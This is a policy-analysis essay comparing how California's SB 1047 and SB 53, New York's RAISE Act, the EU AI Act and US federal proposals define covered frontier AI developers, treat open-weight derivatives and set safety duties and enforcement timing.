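In 2024 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce warned about SB 1047's effect on start-ups. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued that the bill would entrench the largest companies by favouring their models, and models built on them, over new entrants. The Assembly committee replied that the duties applied only to models costing over $100 million to train, and that no agency could lower that figure. This was a good answer on training costs, because a company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model is not a start-up in the ordinary sense, though it may have few staff and almost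 no sales.

SB 53 began without such protection. The version of 8 July 2025 defined a large developer by compute alone. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then proposed adding a revenue test of $100 million, explicitly to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. This went against the expert report published a month earlier, which warned that generic tests of company size could miss influential small developers and catch huge firms from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The warning about small developers applies directly to SB 53, but the one about other industries hardly does, because a supermarket chain with billions in revenue is outside the law unless it also trains a model above 10^26 operations.

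In September, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million as a concession to opponents, sparing companies between those figures the heavier duties. But they also brought smaller companies back under a lighter set of duties. July's proposal covered only developers above the revenue threshold, so model B's developer would have had no duties. The September version required the same developer to publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents.

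The Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the revenue test in a September letter, reproduced by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models. They described their objection as consistent with their 2024 position, and it was, in that they had always wanted rules based on risk. But they had objected to burdens on start-ups in 2024 and were now objecting to an exemption for small companies, and a drafter would struggle to satisfy both objections.

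DeepSeek is also an awkward example because the company became famous for getting strong results from comparatively little computing. When Pistillo and Villalobos checked at the end of December 2024, no known model from any developer had passed 10^26, and about 20 appeared to have passed 10^25. Deleting the revenue test would not extend a bill to models below its compute threshold. The trade groups' example is therefore a stronger argument against the compute threshold than against the revenue test, and a drafter persuaded by it would have to lower that threshold or add a capability test.

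### Ageing and evasion

A fixed compute threshold can prove too high or too low. In June 2024 the Assembly committee's staff thought it possible, though unlikely, that the leading models, trained with about a tenth of the bill's threshold, could cause a catastrophe. They wrote that with better data and designs, a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to. They also considered the opposite case, in which models trained with 10^26 operations prove harmless and the state wastes time reviewing them while models a thousand times larger are in use. Their 2025 analysis of SB 53 repeats a projection that some models would use about 100 times as much training compute by 2026 as in 2023, and about 10,000 times as much by 2030. If so, a threshold that excluded every known model in 2024 will cover a growing number of models.

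Cost thresholds become outdated more predictably, because computing tends to get cheaper. In the example above, if the rent for a chip fell from $2 to $1.15 an hour, training model B would cost $96 million, and SB 1047 would no longer cover the model even though it hadn't changed. The bill also raised its dollar threshold with inflation each year, which would have widened the gap between the threshold and the training cost.

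Developers might also stay below a compute threshold deliberately. Pistillo and Villalobos examined several techniques that could help them, and estimated the savings:

- In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. They suggest allowing for savings of up to about tenfold from this and similar kinds of reuse. On that basis a regulator would treat a distilled model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP as if it had taken 3.6 × 10^26.
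- In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting afresh, and saves between 20% and 76%. At the upper end, model B would need about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well under the American threshold.
- A developer can also let a finished model do more computing on each answer. Using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount usually makes up for about 100 times less training.

The last technique is the hardest for a drafter to address because the extra computing happens after training, when the threshold no longer counts it. The developer pays for this computing again with every answer, which makes the technique poorly suited to a mass-market chatbot, but someone with a few very valuable questions might well pay for it.

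These are estimates of what developers could do, and Pistillo and Villalobos say that most of the underlying experiments were not designed to measure such savings. They propose keeping the threshold but counting more compute towards it, including fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute. Legislators have done some of this. The EU counts cumulative compute, and New York adds a developer's later modifications to the original training run. Neither rule clearly addresses a small model that learned from another small model.

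### Who may move the line

Bommasani and colleagues insisted that lawmakers should provide a way to update threshold values if they become outdated, and also to replace the measure itself. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by delegated act (a form of secondary legislation) as algorithms and hardware improve. California assigned responsibility for changing its thresholds to four different bodies in fifteen months.

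| Version | Who could revise the definition | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | A new Frontier Model Division, by yearly regulation from 2027 | It could change the compute figures but not the $100 million floor |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | The existing Government Operations Agency, from 2027 | The power began only in 2027 |
| SB 53, July 2025 | The Attorney General, by yearly regulation from 2027 | No power to add poorly resourced developers, or those far behind the frontier |
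| SB 53, as signed | The Legislature, after a yearly report from the Department of Technology | Every change needs a new statute |

The August 2024 transfer followed from the decision to abolish the Frontier Model Division and did not change the substance of the power. The Attorney General's version in 2025 was more cautious. It required him to prefer definitions that developers could apply early and easily and that outsiders could verify. These criteria are almost exactly the practical ones in the expert report. If he concluded that smaller developers had become dangerous, he could only send the Legislature a proposal.

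That power was also removed in September. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Department of Technology recommends updates, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them. The department can now recommend a wider range of criteria, including ones based on capability.

Opponents seem to have had more success against the power to revise the threshold than against the threshold itself. The 10^26 figure survived the veto, the expert group's doubts and the trade groups' letter, and New York uses it too. The power to revise it was reduced from binding regulation to advice, and committee staff listed its removal as a concession to opponents. The expert report cannot explain the change, because it favored the opposite. Legislators were also moving other work away from the Attorney General at the time, such as receiving incident reports, which might explain why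 he lost this power but not why no other agency received it.

The evidence is weaker on who asked for the Attorney General's power to be removed. The trade groups' published objections from September do not mention that power, perhaps because he had already lost it. Legislators may also have preferred to keep the decision for themselves.

Developers may not have gained in the long run. An agency able to lower the threshold could also have raised it, while a fixed threshold will cover more companies each year as training runs grow. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. Changing the threshold in either direction will require a bill passed by both houses and signed by the governor.

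## Treating open-weight models and fine-tuned derivatives

A compute threshold identifies the company that trained a model. If that company publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and a copy altered by someone else may cause a catastrophe. The person who altered the model may have spent a few thousand dollars, far too little to cross any threshold. Drafters therefore have to decide whether the first developer, the person who modified the model, or nobody is responsible for later versions.

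A company that keeps its weights private is in an easier position because it can refuse to fine-tune a model for a suspicious customer or cut off someone's access. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June 2024 staff analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, noted that independent experts can examine an open model but not the inner workings of a closed one. The same access makes it easier for bad actors to alter an open model.

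### How SB 1047 defined a derivative

As of early June 2024, SB 1047 exempted "derivative models" from most of its requirements. A derivative was any copy of a model, modified or not, unless someone had fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the computing power used to train the original. Committee staff noticed that the definition did not require anyone else to own or run the copy, so a developer could copy its own model onto different hardware and claim the exemption.

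The 25% threshold was also a problem for people who downloaded models, because they did not know the figure it was based on. The bill therefore required any developer whose model others could fine-tune to give them enough information to tell whether they had crossed the threshold.

The committee's amendments replaced the percentage with a fixed cutoff of 3×10^25 FLOP and made the first developer responsible for both its "covered model" (one above the bill's main thresholds) and the "covered model derivatives". The old and new cutoffs are identical for a model trained with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, such as model B in the previous section. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, the old cutoff would have been 2.5×10^26, more than eight times the new one. The fixed cutoff was easier to apply, but it would have become a smaller share of the original training compute as models grew.

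Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the first developer's duties that required control of the model (cybersecurity, shutdown and incident reporting) applied only to derivatives it controlled. The developer therefore did not have to monitor or switch off copies that others had downloaded.

The duties that applied before release were broader. The developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. It had to explain how its tests accounted for later modifications and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to make a derivative's actions traceable to that derivative, as far as reasonably possible. It could not release a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative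 would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This ban covered public as well as commercial use, so it applied even when the developer gave the weights away free.

Concentrating the duties before release makes some sense, because publishing the weights is the last decision the original developer controls. It also requires the developer to predict what strangers will do to the model.

### Whether a developer could test for later versions

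Committee staff doubted that the first developer could guarantee a model's safety through nearly a third as much further training as the original had taken, as the 3×10^25 threshold required. They compared leaked specifications, which suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, with the company's report that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples. Those examples amount to roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one part in 65 million of GPT-4's training data.

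The leaked figure may be wrong, and fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour without making it dangerous. But even if the figure were off by a factor of 100, the amount of fine-tuning that can alter a model would still be far smaller than the amount that would have made someone else responsible for it. Almost every harmful modification would fall below that threshold, leaving the original developer responsible.

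A compute threshold low enough to cover someone who strips out a model's safeguards would also cover a graduate student teaching the model Welsh, because the two projects might use the same amount of compute. The student would then have the duties of a frontier laboratory. Under its proposed powers, the Frontier Model Division could have set better thresholds as evidence accumulated, but no such threshold can separate two projects that use the same amount of compute.

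The June amendments made the testing duty less specific. The earlier text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. It also required reasonable safeguards to stop anyone from using the model to create a derivative that caused a critical harm. The new text required the developer to describe how its tests assessed the risks of later modification, and to put reasonable safeguards against critical harm in place for the model and its derivatives.

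### A $4 million and a $12 million fine-tune

In August, legislators added a cost condition. A fine-tuned model would count as a new covered model, with the fine-tuner as its developer, only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. In July, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) had described only a compute threshold for derivatives, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next amended version to 19 August.

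Calvin, who wrote for one of the bill's co-sponsors, accurately summarised the change as a guarantee that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no obligations as a developer. Those who spent more became developers only if they also met the compute condition.

Suppose two companies each download model B, which its developer trained when chips rented for $2 an hour. One spends $4 million on computing to fine-tune it, and the other spends $12 million. At that rental price, the illustrative chips used earlier, which sustain 4×10^14 operations a second, perform 7.2×10^17 operations per dollar. The $4 million run therefore uses 2.9×10^24 FLOP and the $12 million run uses 8.6×10^24. Both are well below the compute threshold, which would cost about $42 million to reach. The bill priced fine-tuning at the market rate when it began, so the table also includes a case in which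 computing is much cheaper.

| Fine-tune of model B | Chip rent per hour | Compute used | Who answers for the result, June text | Who answers for the result, August text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $2.00 | 2.9×10^24 | First developer | Not the fine-tuner; probably the first developer |
| $12 million | $2.00 | 8.6×10^24 | First developer | First developer |
| $12 million | $0.50 | 3.5×10^25 | Fine-tuner | Fine-tuner |
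| $4 million | $0.15 | 3.8×10^25 | Fine-tuner | Not the fine-tuner; probably the first developer |

The "probably" is there because the August text seems to contain a drafting mistake. It put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative as well as the definition of a covered model. Under a literal reading, a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A model fine-tuned for $4 million was therefore neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one, even though an unmodified copy, which cost nothing to make, was a derivative.

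Legislators probably did not intend this. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, assumed in *Guide to SB 1047*, his close reading of the August text, that the original developer remained responsible for the cheaper fine-tunes. The bill also required the original developer's tests to address post-training modifications, which it defined without reference to cost. Still, a company facing a lawsuit could have argued that its duties did not extend to a $4 million fine-tune. A drafter can avoid the problem by defining a derivative as any copy or modified version that is not itself a covered model.

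At $2 per chip-hour, the $10 million floor doesn't affect whether the fine-tuner is covered, because reaching the compute threshold already costs more than four times that amount. The floor would matter only if prices fell or the state lowered the compute threshold. Mowshowitz expected 3×10^25 FLOP to cost less than $10 million by January 2027, which would require the chips in this example to rent for less than 48 cents an hour. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the compute threshold but not the dollar floor, so it could not have extended the law to fine-tuners spending less than $10 million.

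The floor helped only people who download models, not companies that release them, although Calvin presented it as a protection for open source. In the table's last row, the June text makes the fine-tuner responsible, while the August text, as usually read, makes the first developer responsible again. Anthropic's proposed alternative, 10% of the original training cost, would have had the same effect on a larger scale for expensive models.

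A related amendment dealt with models that several parties fine-tune in turn. A downloader may not know how much fine-tuning a model has already had, so under the August text only a person's own fine-tuning counted toward the threshold. If one company adds 2×10^25 FLOP and another later adds the same amount, neither becomes a developer, although their combined total exceeds the threshold. Calvin argued that ordinary legal principles would stop people from splitting a run between them to evade the rule.

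### How much the causation amendment conceded

The August amendments also addressed the harder question of whether the first developer should be liable for harm that someone else deliberately caused with a modified copy. Legislators changed "enabled" to "materially enabled" in the definition of critical harm and excluded harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model or its derivatives did not cause or materially enable.

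Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who turns a safe model into a dangerous one. The first developer would not be liable if that person could have built a dangerous model from scratch just as easily. He said this clarified that the bill did not override ordinary negligence law. Mowshowitz likewise thought that courts would probably have reached the same result without the word "materially". By its supporters' own account, the amendment reassured opponents more than it created a new defence.

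Calvin's example would also seldom apply, because a covered model cost more than $100 million to train and few criminals could build one from scratch. A more realistic defence is that another model that was already available would have served the attacker equally well, but the developer would still have to show that its own release had made no material difference.

The bill separately excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. In June, committee staff worried that information online might itself have come from another advanced AI. The August text partly addressed this by requiring that the information be available from a source other than a covered model or its derivative. Output from a smaller open-weight model could therefore still have counted as publicly accessible.

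### The open-source objections

The California Chamber of Commerce made the central objection in a letter for a coalition of trade associations, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Chamber argued that developers might be liable for downstream uses "over which they have no control", and that this would impede their ability to release open models. It said liability should instead rest with the user who intended the harm.

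The Chamber was right that the first developer could be liable for a copy of its model that a stranger had modified. The August text kept this liability. A developer could not have avoided it with an open licence that made downloaders accept the legal risk, because the bill voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products.

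But the letter exaggerated in describing liability as "automatically defaulting" to a developer that could not foresee or block every conceivable use. The June text required "reasonable assurance" of safety and specified that this did not mean full or practical certainty, and in August legislators replaced that standard with reasonable care. The bill's duties were additional to those in other laws, so a court could hold both the person who misused the model and a careless developer responsible.

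Some opponents also believed that open-weight developers would have to build a kill switch into their models or shut down copies on other people's computers. Mowshowitz replied that they had this "backwards", because the duty covered only copies under the developer's control. He considered this a troubling special exemption for open models, since nobody could recall a dangerous one in an emergency. The committee had narrowed the shutdown definition in June after objections from the open-source community, so by August the complaint was out of date.

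A stronger form of the objection is that the release ban, though worded identically for open and closed models, would have affected them differently. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and its developer has trained it to refuse such requests. If the developer keeps the weights private, it can argue that the refusals and its monitoring of customers make the remaining risk reasonable. If it publishes the weights, other people may be able to remove the refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning, and the developer can't monitor how they use the model. The ban might therefore have allowed the developer to sell access to the model through a website but not to publish its weights. It would have had little effect on models without dangerous capabilities, whether open or closed.

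Legislators who value open release for its own sake will object to a rule that becomes stricter for open models as they become more capable. Those concerned mainly with catastrophic misuse will think the rule is working as intended, since safeguards that anyone can remove offer less protection.

The Chamber of Progress thought the bill favoured models built on those of the largest companies, so it was in effect complaining that the bill treated derivatives too leniently. It and the Chamber of Commerce both opposed the bill, but a drafter could not easily satisfy both. Moving more responsibility to the fine-tuner would relieve the original developer, as the Chamber of Commerce wanted, but burden the many small companies that build on open models.

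Opponents succeeded in narrowing the bill's treatment of derivatives, but the first developer's responsibility for modified copies, their main objection, remained in the bill until the veto.

### Open weights in SB 53, RAISE and the FRONTIER Act

SB 53 has no separate category for derivatives. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", according to the text reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack. Publishing the weights fits that definition, so a developer above the compute threshold that releases an open-weight model has the same duty to publish a report as one that sells access.

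SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from deployment, which includes making a model available for modification. A large developer that publishes its model's weights should therefore consider foreseeable modifications when it assesses these risks. But the developer's own safety framework determines how it does so, and SB 53 has no release ban to enforce the result of the assessment.

SB 53 is less clear about fine-tuners. It counts the computing from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a fine-tuned copy of model B would be a frontier model. If the law also attributed the original developer's computing to the fine-tuner, a hobbyist who spent $100 on fine-tuning model B would become a frontier developer, which legislators can hardly have intended. But the definition of "frontier developer" refers to the computing that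 the person "has used, or intends to use". On this more plausible reading, a fine-tuner would need to use more than 10^26 operations itself, over three times SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning. Both the $4 million and the $12 million companies would then be outside the law at any of the prices in the table.

SB 53 kept modified versions of two of SB 1047's limits on causation. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and harm from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere. The second exclusion is narrower than in SB 1047 because the other source cannot be a foundation model of any size. A developer can no longer rely on it by showing that a smaller open-weight model already gives the same answer.

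It is hard to credit the open-source campaign with ending derivative liability. SB 53 dropped the release ban and the general duty to take reasonable care, which had made responsibility for derivatives so contentious. Without those duties, legislators would have had little use for a derivative category, whatever their reason for removing them.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, New York's RAISE Act originally required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, a narrower standard than California's. The amended act follows SB 53 on catastrophic risk and fine-tuning compute, though its university exemption also protects some of the people most likely to study and modify open models.

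The federal proposal builds on the same definitions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that a discussion draft from June 2026 closely tracked the state frontier laws. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats California's wording on deployment and nearly all of its wording on fine-tuning compute. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the sponsors' overview of the whole bill, mentions neither an exemption for open weights nor a rule on derivatives.

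The bill requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a model with a "substantial modification", and gives "releasing a model weight" as an example, provided that the change calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. In that case, a developer that had sold access to a closed model would have to publish its risk assessment, with permitted redactions, before or when it published the weights. The duty to describe cybersecurity measures covers only "nonpublic" weights, so it would not apply to weights the developer had already published. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for which changes count as substantial.

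## Choosing the safety duty and the moment of enforcement

After deciding which developers a bill covers, a drafter must choose what safety duty they owe the public and when the state may enforce it. People arguing about SB 1047 often treated these as one choice. A bill can require a developer to show that its model is safe, to take sensible precautions, or only to keep its own promises. Whichever duty it sets, it can let the state go to court as soon as the developer falls short, or only after someone has been hurt. Anthropic's July 2024 complaint about "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" combined an objection to the duty ("prescriptive") with an objection to the timing ("pre-harm").

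A drafter can combine any safety duty with any moment of enforcement. A law could set a demanding standard and let the state act only after a disaster, or it could require a developer only to follow its own plan and fine it as soon as it stops. California ended up close to the second arrangement, although the final text of SB 1047 had moved towards the first.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

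In the spring of 2024, SB 1047 excused a developer from many duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. In early April CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce's advocacy site, objected that this required a certainty that was "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". The California Legislature's version of 5 June changed the standard to "reasonable assurance", which is short of full certainty. This change addresses the Chamber's complaint fairly directly, but the bill had gone through four other rounds of amendment since the complaint, so the Chamber may have had little to do with it.

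In August, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody can foresee every harm.

A developer can behave with reasonable care and still lack the evidence needed for reasonable assurance. Suppose it runs every sensible test for whether its model helps with biological weapons, and the results are ambiguous. The June committee text required the developer's safety plan to identify tests and results sufficient to provide reasonable assurance that the model posed no unreasonable risk. Ambiguous results could hardly provide that assurance, however hard the developer had tried. The August text required a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, and this developer would probably have met that requirement.

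American courts sometimes define reasonable care with a formula from the 1947 case *United States v. Carroll Towing*. A developer is careless to skip a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. If a $2 million test would prevent a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster, P × L is $10 million and the developer should run it. If the chance is one in 10,000, P × L is $1 million and skipping the test is defensible. Nobody knows P for frontier models to within a factor of ten, so two honest experts could disagree about whether the same developer had been careless.

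To reduce this uncertainty, the August text listed factors for a court to consider, including how the developer's plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Most of these factors closely resembled ones in the 5 June version, which would have required the proposed Frontier Model Division to draft jury instructions based on them, starting with the rigour and detail of the developer's plan. Anthropic's July letter requested a clause about the quality of the plan. That request may explain why legislators moved the factors into the main rules, but it can't explain where they came from, so the clause is weaker evidence of Anthropic's influence than the letter and the final text alone suggest.

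### How penalties and injunctions changed places

After the August amendments, the Attorney General could still sue a developer before a catastrophe, although some press accounts reported otherwise. The amendments made it harder to get fines before harm occurred but easier to get court orders.

| What the Attorney General could seek before any harm | Text of 5 June 2024 | Text as passed in August 2024 |
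|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty against a developer | Yes, for violations from January 2026 | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety |
| Injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | Yes, with no special condition in the bill |
| Order to delete the model | Only for an imminent risk or threat to public safety | No longer listed |

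Calvin described the new injunction rule as a simplification. California courts already grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so he considered the standard high but reachable. The Attorney General could also have asked for declaratory relief, a ruling that the developer had broken the law, without any penalty.

The California Legislature's final text also allowed fines for harm well short of a catastrophe. A violation qualified if it caused bodily harm to one person, harm to property, or theft, and none of these had to approach the $500 million in damage that the bill used in defining critical harm. If a developer neglected its cybersecurity and thieves copied a model's weights, the Attorney General could have argued that this was theft of property. The phrase "imminent risk or threat to public safety" was also ambiguous. "Imminent" most naturally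 describes both the risk and the threat, but a state lawyer might have argued that a threat did not need to be imminent. Writing "imminent risk or imminent threat" would make the narrower meaning clear.

The harm condition did not protect cloud companies that failed to check their customers, or auditors who broke the auditing rules deliberately or recklessly. Both could be fined even if no harm occurred. Oddly, this meant an auditor could have been fined for a reckless audit of a developer whose own violation carried no fine.

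Anthropic had wanted to limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, ignored or misrepresented safety plans and to imminent, catastrophic risks. The August text restricted civil penalties more than the company had asked. Without harm or an imminent risk, a developer that never published a plan could have faced an injunction but no civil penalty under the bill. The text restricted injunctions less than Anthropic wanted, because the state could still ask a court to enforce the general duty of care.

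The opposition was probably effective, since Calvin attributed the limit on penalties to concerns about "premature enforcement". It is less clear that Anthropic caused the limit, because in June, a month before the company's letter, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that Senator Wiener had promised further work on the enforcement provisions. Their summary does not specify which way he meant to change them.

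### Whether liability after harm is enough

Anthropic's alternative was deterrence, in which developers would write their own safety plans and be held responsible for them if a catastrophe occurred. The company argued that developers know their own systems better than officials do, and would adjust their precautions as they learned more. It also thought the approach should appeal to people who doubt that catastrophic risks are real, because they could decline to take precautions and would face consequences only if they were wrong.

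Under the proposal, a developer could be liable even when someone else had deliberately used its model to cause the catastrophe. Anthropic admitted that the law does not treat other tools this way, and that no court would blame a laptop maker if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack. It argued that a laptop maker can't realistically prevent this, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse. That distinction is reasonable for closed models but weaker for open-weight models, since other people may be able to remove the refusals.

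The usual reply is that compensation after a catastrophe comes too late. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that governments will almost certainly act too late if they wait for concrete harms before regulating frontier AI. This is a persuasive argument for legislating early, but it does not settle when the state should be able to enforce the law. A liability statute passed today could also change what developers do before anyone is hurt.

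A better objection is that a company cannot pay more in damages than it is worth, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer is worth $20 billion, the expected damage is $50 million, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $2 million. A $10 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worth its cost to the public but not to the developer. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover losses that large, but damages still could not compensate the people killed.

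After an attack, victims would also have to prove that the attacker used a particular model, that the developer's precautions were deficient, and that better ones would have made a difference. If developers expect most such claims to fail, the threat of liability will deter them less.

Despite these objections, officials may not know which precautions to require. Enforcement before harm could then force a developer to spend money on tests that measure the wrong thing, which Anthropic considered a substantial risk. The strength of each side's case depends mainly on whether the largest plausible harm exceeds what a developer could pay, and on how much regulators can learn before it happens. Anthropic proposed a compromise that allowed the state to act before harm occurred if a catastrophe was imminent.

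### A skipped test under five texts

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in yearly revenue and a model above every threshold discussed so far. Its published safety plan promises that outside biologists will test whether the model can help someone make pathogens. The launch is running late, so the company skips this test and releases the model, and no harm results. This example assumes that the penalty provisions of each text are in force and that no imminent danger can be shown.

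| Text | What the company did wrong | Can the state fine it without harm? | Does the text also ban unreasonably risky releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 5 June 2024 | Failed to implement its protocol as written | Yes | Yes |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Failed to implement its protocol as written | No | Yes |
| SB 53, as signed in 2025 | Failed to follow its own framework | Yes | No |
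| RAISE, as passed in June 2025 | Failed to implement its protocol | Yes | Yes |
| RAISE, as amended in 2026 | Failed to follow its own framework | Yes | No |

Under the August text, the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the company to run the missing test, but would have had to persuade the judge that the omission threatened irreparable injury. The bill's yearly audit might also have made the omission public.

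On these facts, SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed, about when the state can fine a developer. Its maximum penalty is lower and it has no general duty of care, but the state can fine a developer for breaking its own promise before any injury occurs. People who describe SB 53 as simply a weaker SB 1047 tend to miss this, perhaps because they compare it with the earlier, better-known versions of that bill.

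If the company in the example had never promised the biology test in its framework, omitting the test would not count as a departure from that framework under SB 53. Under SB 1047, the omission might still have been a violation, because a court could have decided that a developer taking reasonable care would have run the test. SB 53 also allows a company that regrets a promise to revise its framework, provided that it publishes the change with a justification.

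### Enforcing promises but not a standard

These texts can be read as keeping enforcement before harm occurs for honesty and for developers' adherence to their own plans, while dropping enforcement of a safety standard set by the state. SB 53 fits this reading well, since it penalises a large developer for failing to publish required documents or report incidents, for making false statements, and for departing from its framework. These grounds are close to the ones Anthropic wanted to keep in 2024, apart from its exception for imminent catastrophes. The amended RAISE Act follows the same approach.

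SB 53 probably had this general shape from early on. A legislative analysis of an earlier version, reproduced by the California Legislature, already described enforcement by the Attorney General through a civil penalty, with the amount left blank. Legislators still had to settle the amount, but they never had to remove a harm requirement like the one in SB 1047's final text.

The state still decides which subjects a framework must cover and when reports are due, but it gave up the power to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough. California and New York also adopted only part of the deterrence model. Anthropic had proposed less interference before harm in exchange for clearer responsibility afterwards, and the laws roughly adopted the reduced interference without the clearer responsibility. Someone injured by a frontier model in California would have to rely mainly on ordinary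 negligence or product liability law, as before SB 53.

The pattern is also limited to the United States. The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk, and the European Commission does not have to show that anyone was harmed before fining a provider that fails to do so. The claim therefore holds only for the two American states where legislators tried hardest to pass state-set safety standards and failed.

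### Bans on releasing risky models

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both contained a rule against releasing a model that is too dangerous, which is the most direct form of state-set standard. The Assembly committee's staff defended California's version as "the bare minimum" because it applied only to unreasonable risks of mass casualties or massive economic damage.

The California ban became narrower in one respect and broader in another during the summer of 2024. In June it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. The final text changed this to "will cause or materially enable", which is harder to show. But the June ban covered only commercial and public use, and the final text extended it to any use except training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law. A developer could therefore have broken the final rule by using a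 dangerous model privately, for instance to write its own software.

The move to reasonable care may not have softened the ban. The ban applied where there was an unreasonable risk, and its text did not mention how hard the developer had tried to find out. A court might have read the ban together with the duty of reasonable care, since negligence law also depends on which risks are unreasonable. On a stricter reading, a developer could have run every sensible test, missed the danger, and still broken the law.

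The August text gave the Attorney General less power to act before harm than its wording suggests. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of enabling mass casualties over the next five years, most people would call that risk unreasonable, but it would not clearly be imminent. If it was not imminent, the text would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction against the model's release but not a civil penalty.

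Opponents did not get the California ban deleted before Newsom vetoed the bill. The New York ban lasted longer, until the 2026 chapter amendment deleted it. The version of RAISE that both houses passed prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked "adequate specificity" fits the ban, which relied on the word "unreasonable" and gave developers no numerical limit. But her complaint covered the whole bill, and the amendment replaced much of the original text with language modelled on SB 53, which contains no such ban. The deletion may therefore owe as much to a wish for consistent state laws as to any objection to the ban. Opposition to the ban was probably effective, but the motive for the change is less certain than in the case of SB 1047's penalties.

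### Liability proposals in the EU and Congress

The EU's experience suggests that opponents objected to more than early enforcement, since a proposal that would have applied after harm did not have an easier time. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people injured by AI systems win fault-based claims in national courts. Judges could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant showed that a provider had breached a relevant duty, and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced what the system did, the court could have presumed that it had, unless the provider proved otherwise.

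The proposed AI Liability Directive addressed the difficulty of proving claims after harm, which weakens deterrence. The European Commission listed it for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme, published that February, because it foresaw no agreement. Critics had called the directive unnecessary after the EU revised its product liability rules in 2024 to cover software explicitly, and that revision is a plausible alternative explanation for the withdrawal. The EU kept a state-set duty that it can enforce before harm and dropped a proposal to make claims after harm easier, which is roughly the reverse of what Anthropic recommended in California.

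US Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and allow injured people, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General to sue over defects such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. The bill is not limited to frontier models, so a small chatbot company could be sued. In the example of the skipped test, no user could claim for an injury because nobody was hurt. Two other federal proposals, the CLAIM Act and the AI Agent Accountability Act, also concern liability.

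The most ambitious federal idea is a bill that Senate negotiators were drafting in September, described in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). It would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. The bill would apply to the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them.

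The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, and the account comes from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and one other person familiar with the talks. It is unclear from the account whether a regulator could fine a company for neglecting the duty of care before any harm had occurred. How closely the duty resembles the one in SB 1047 would depend on whether a regulator had that power.

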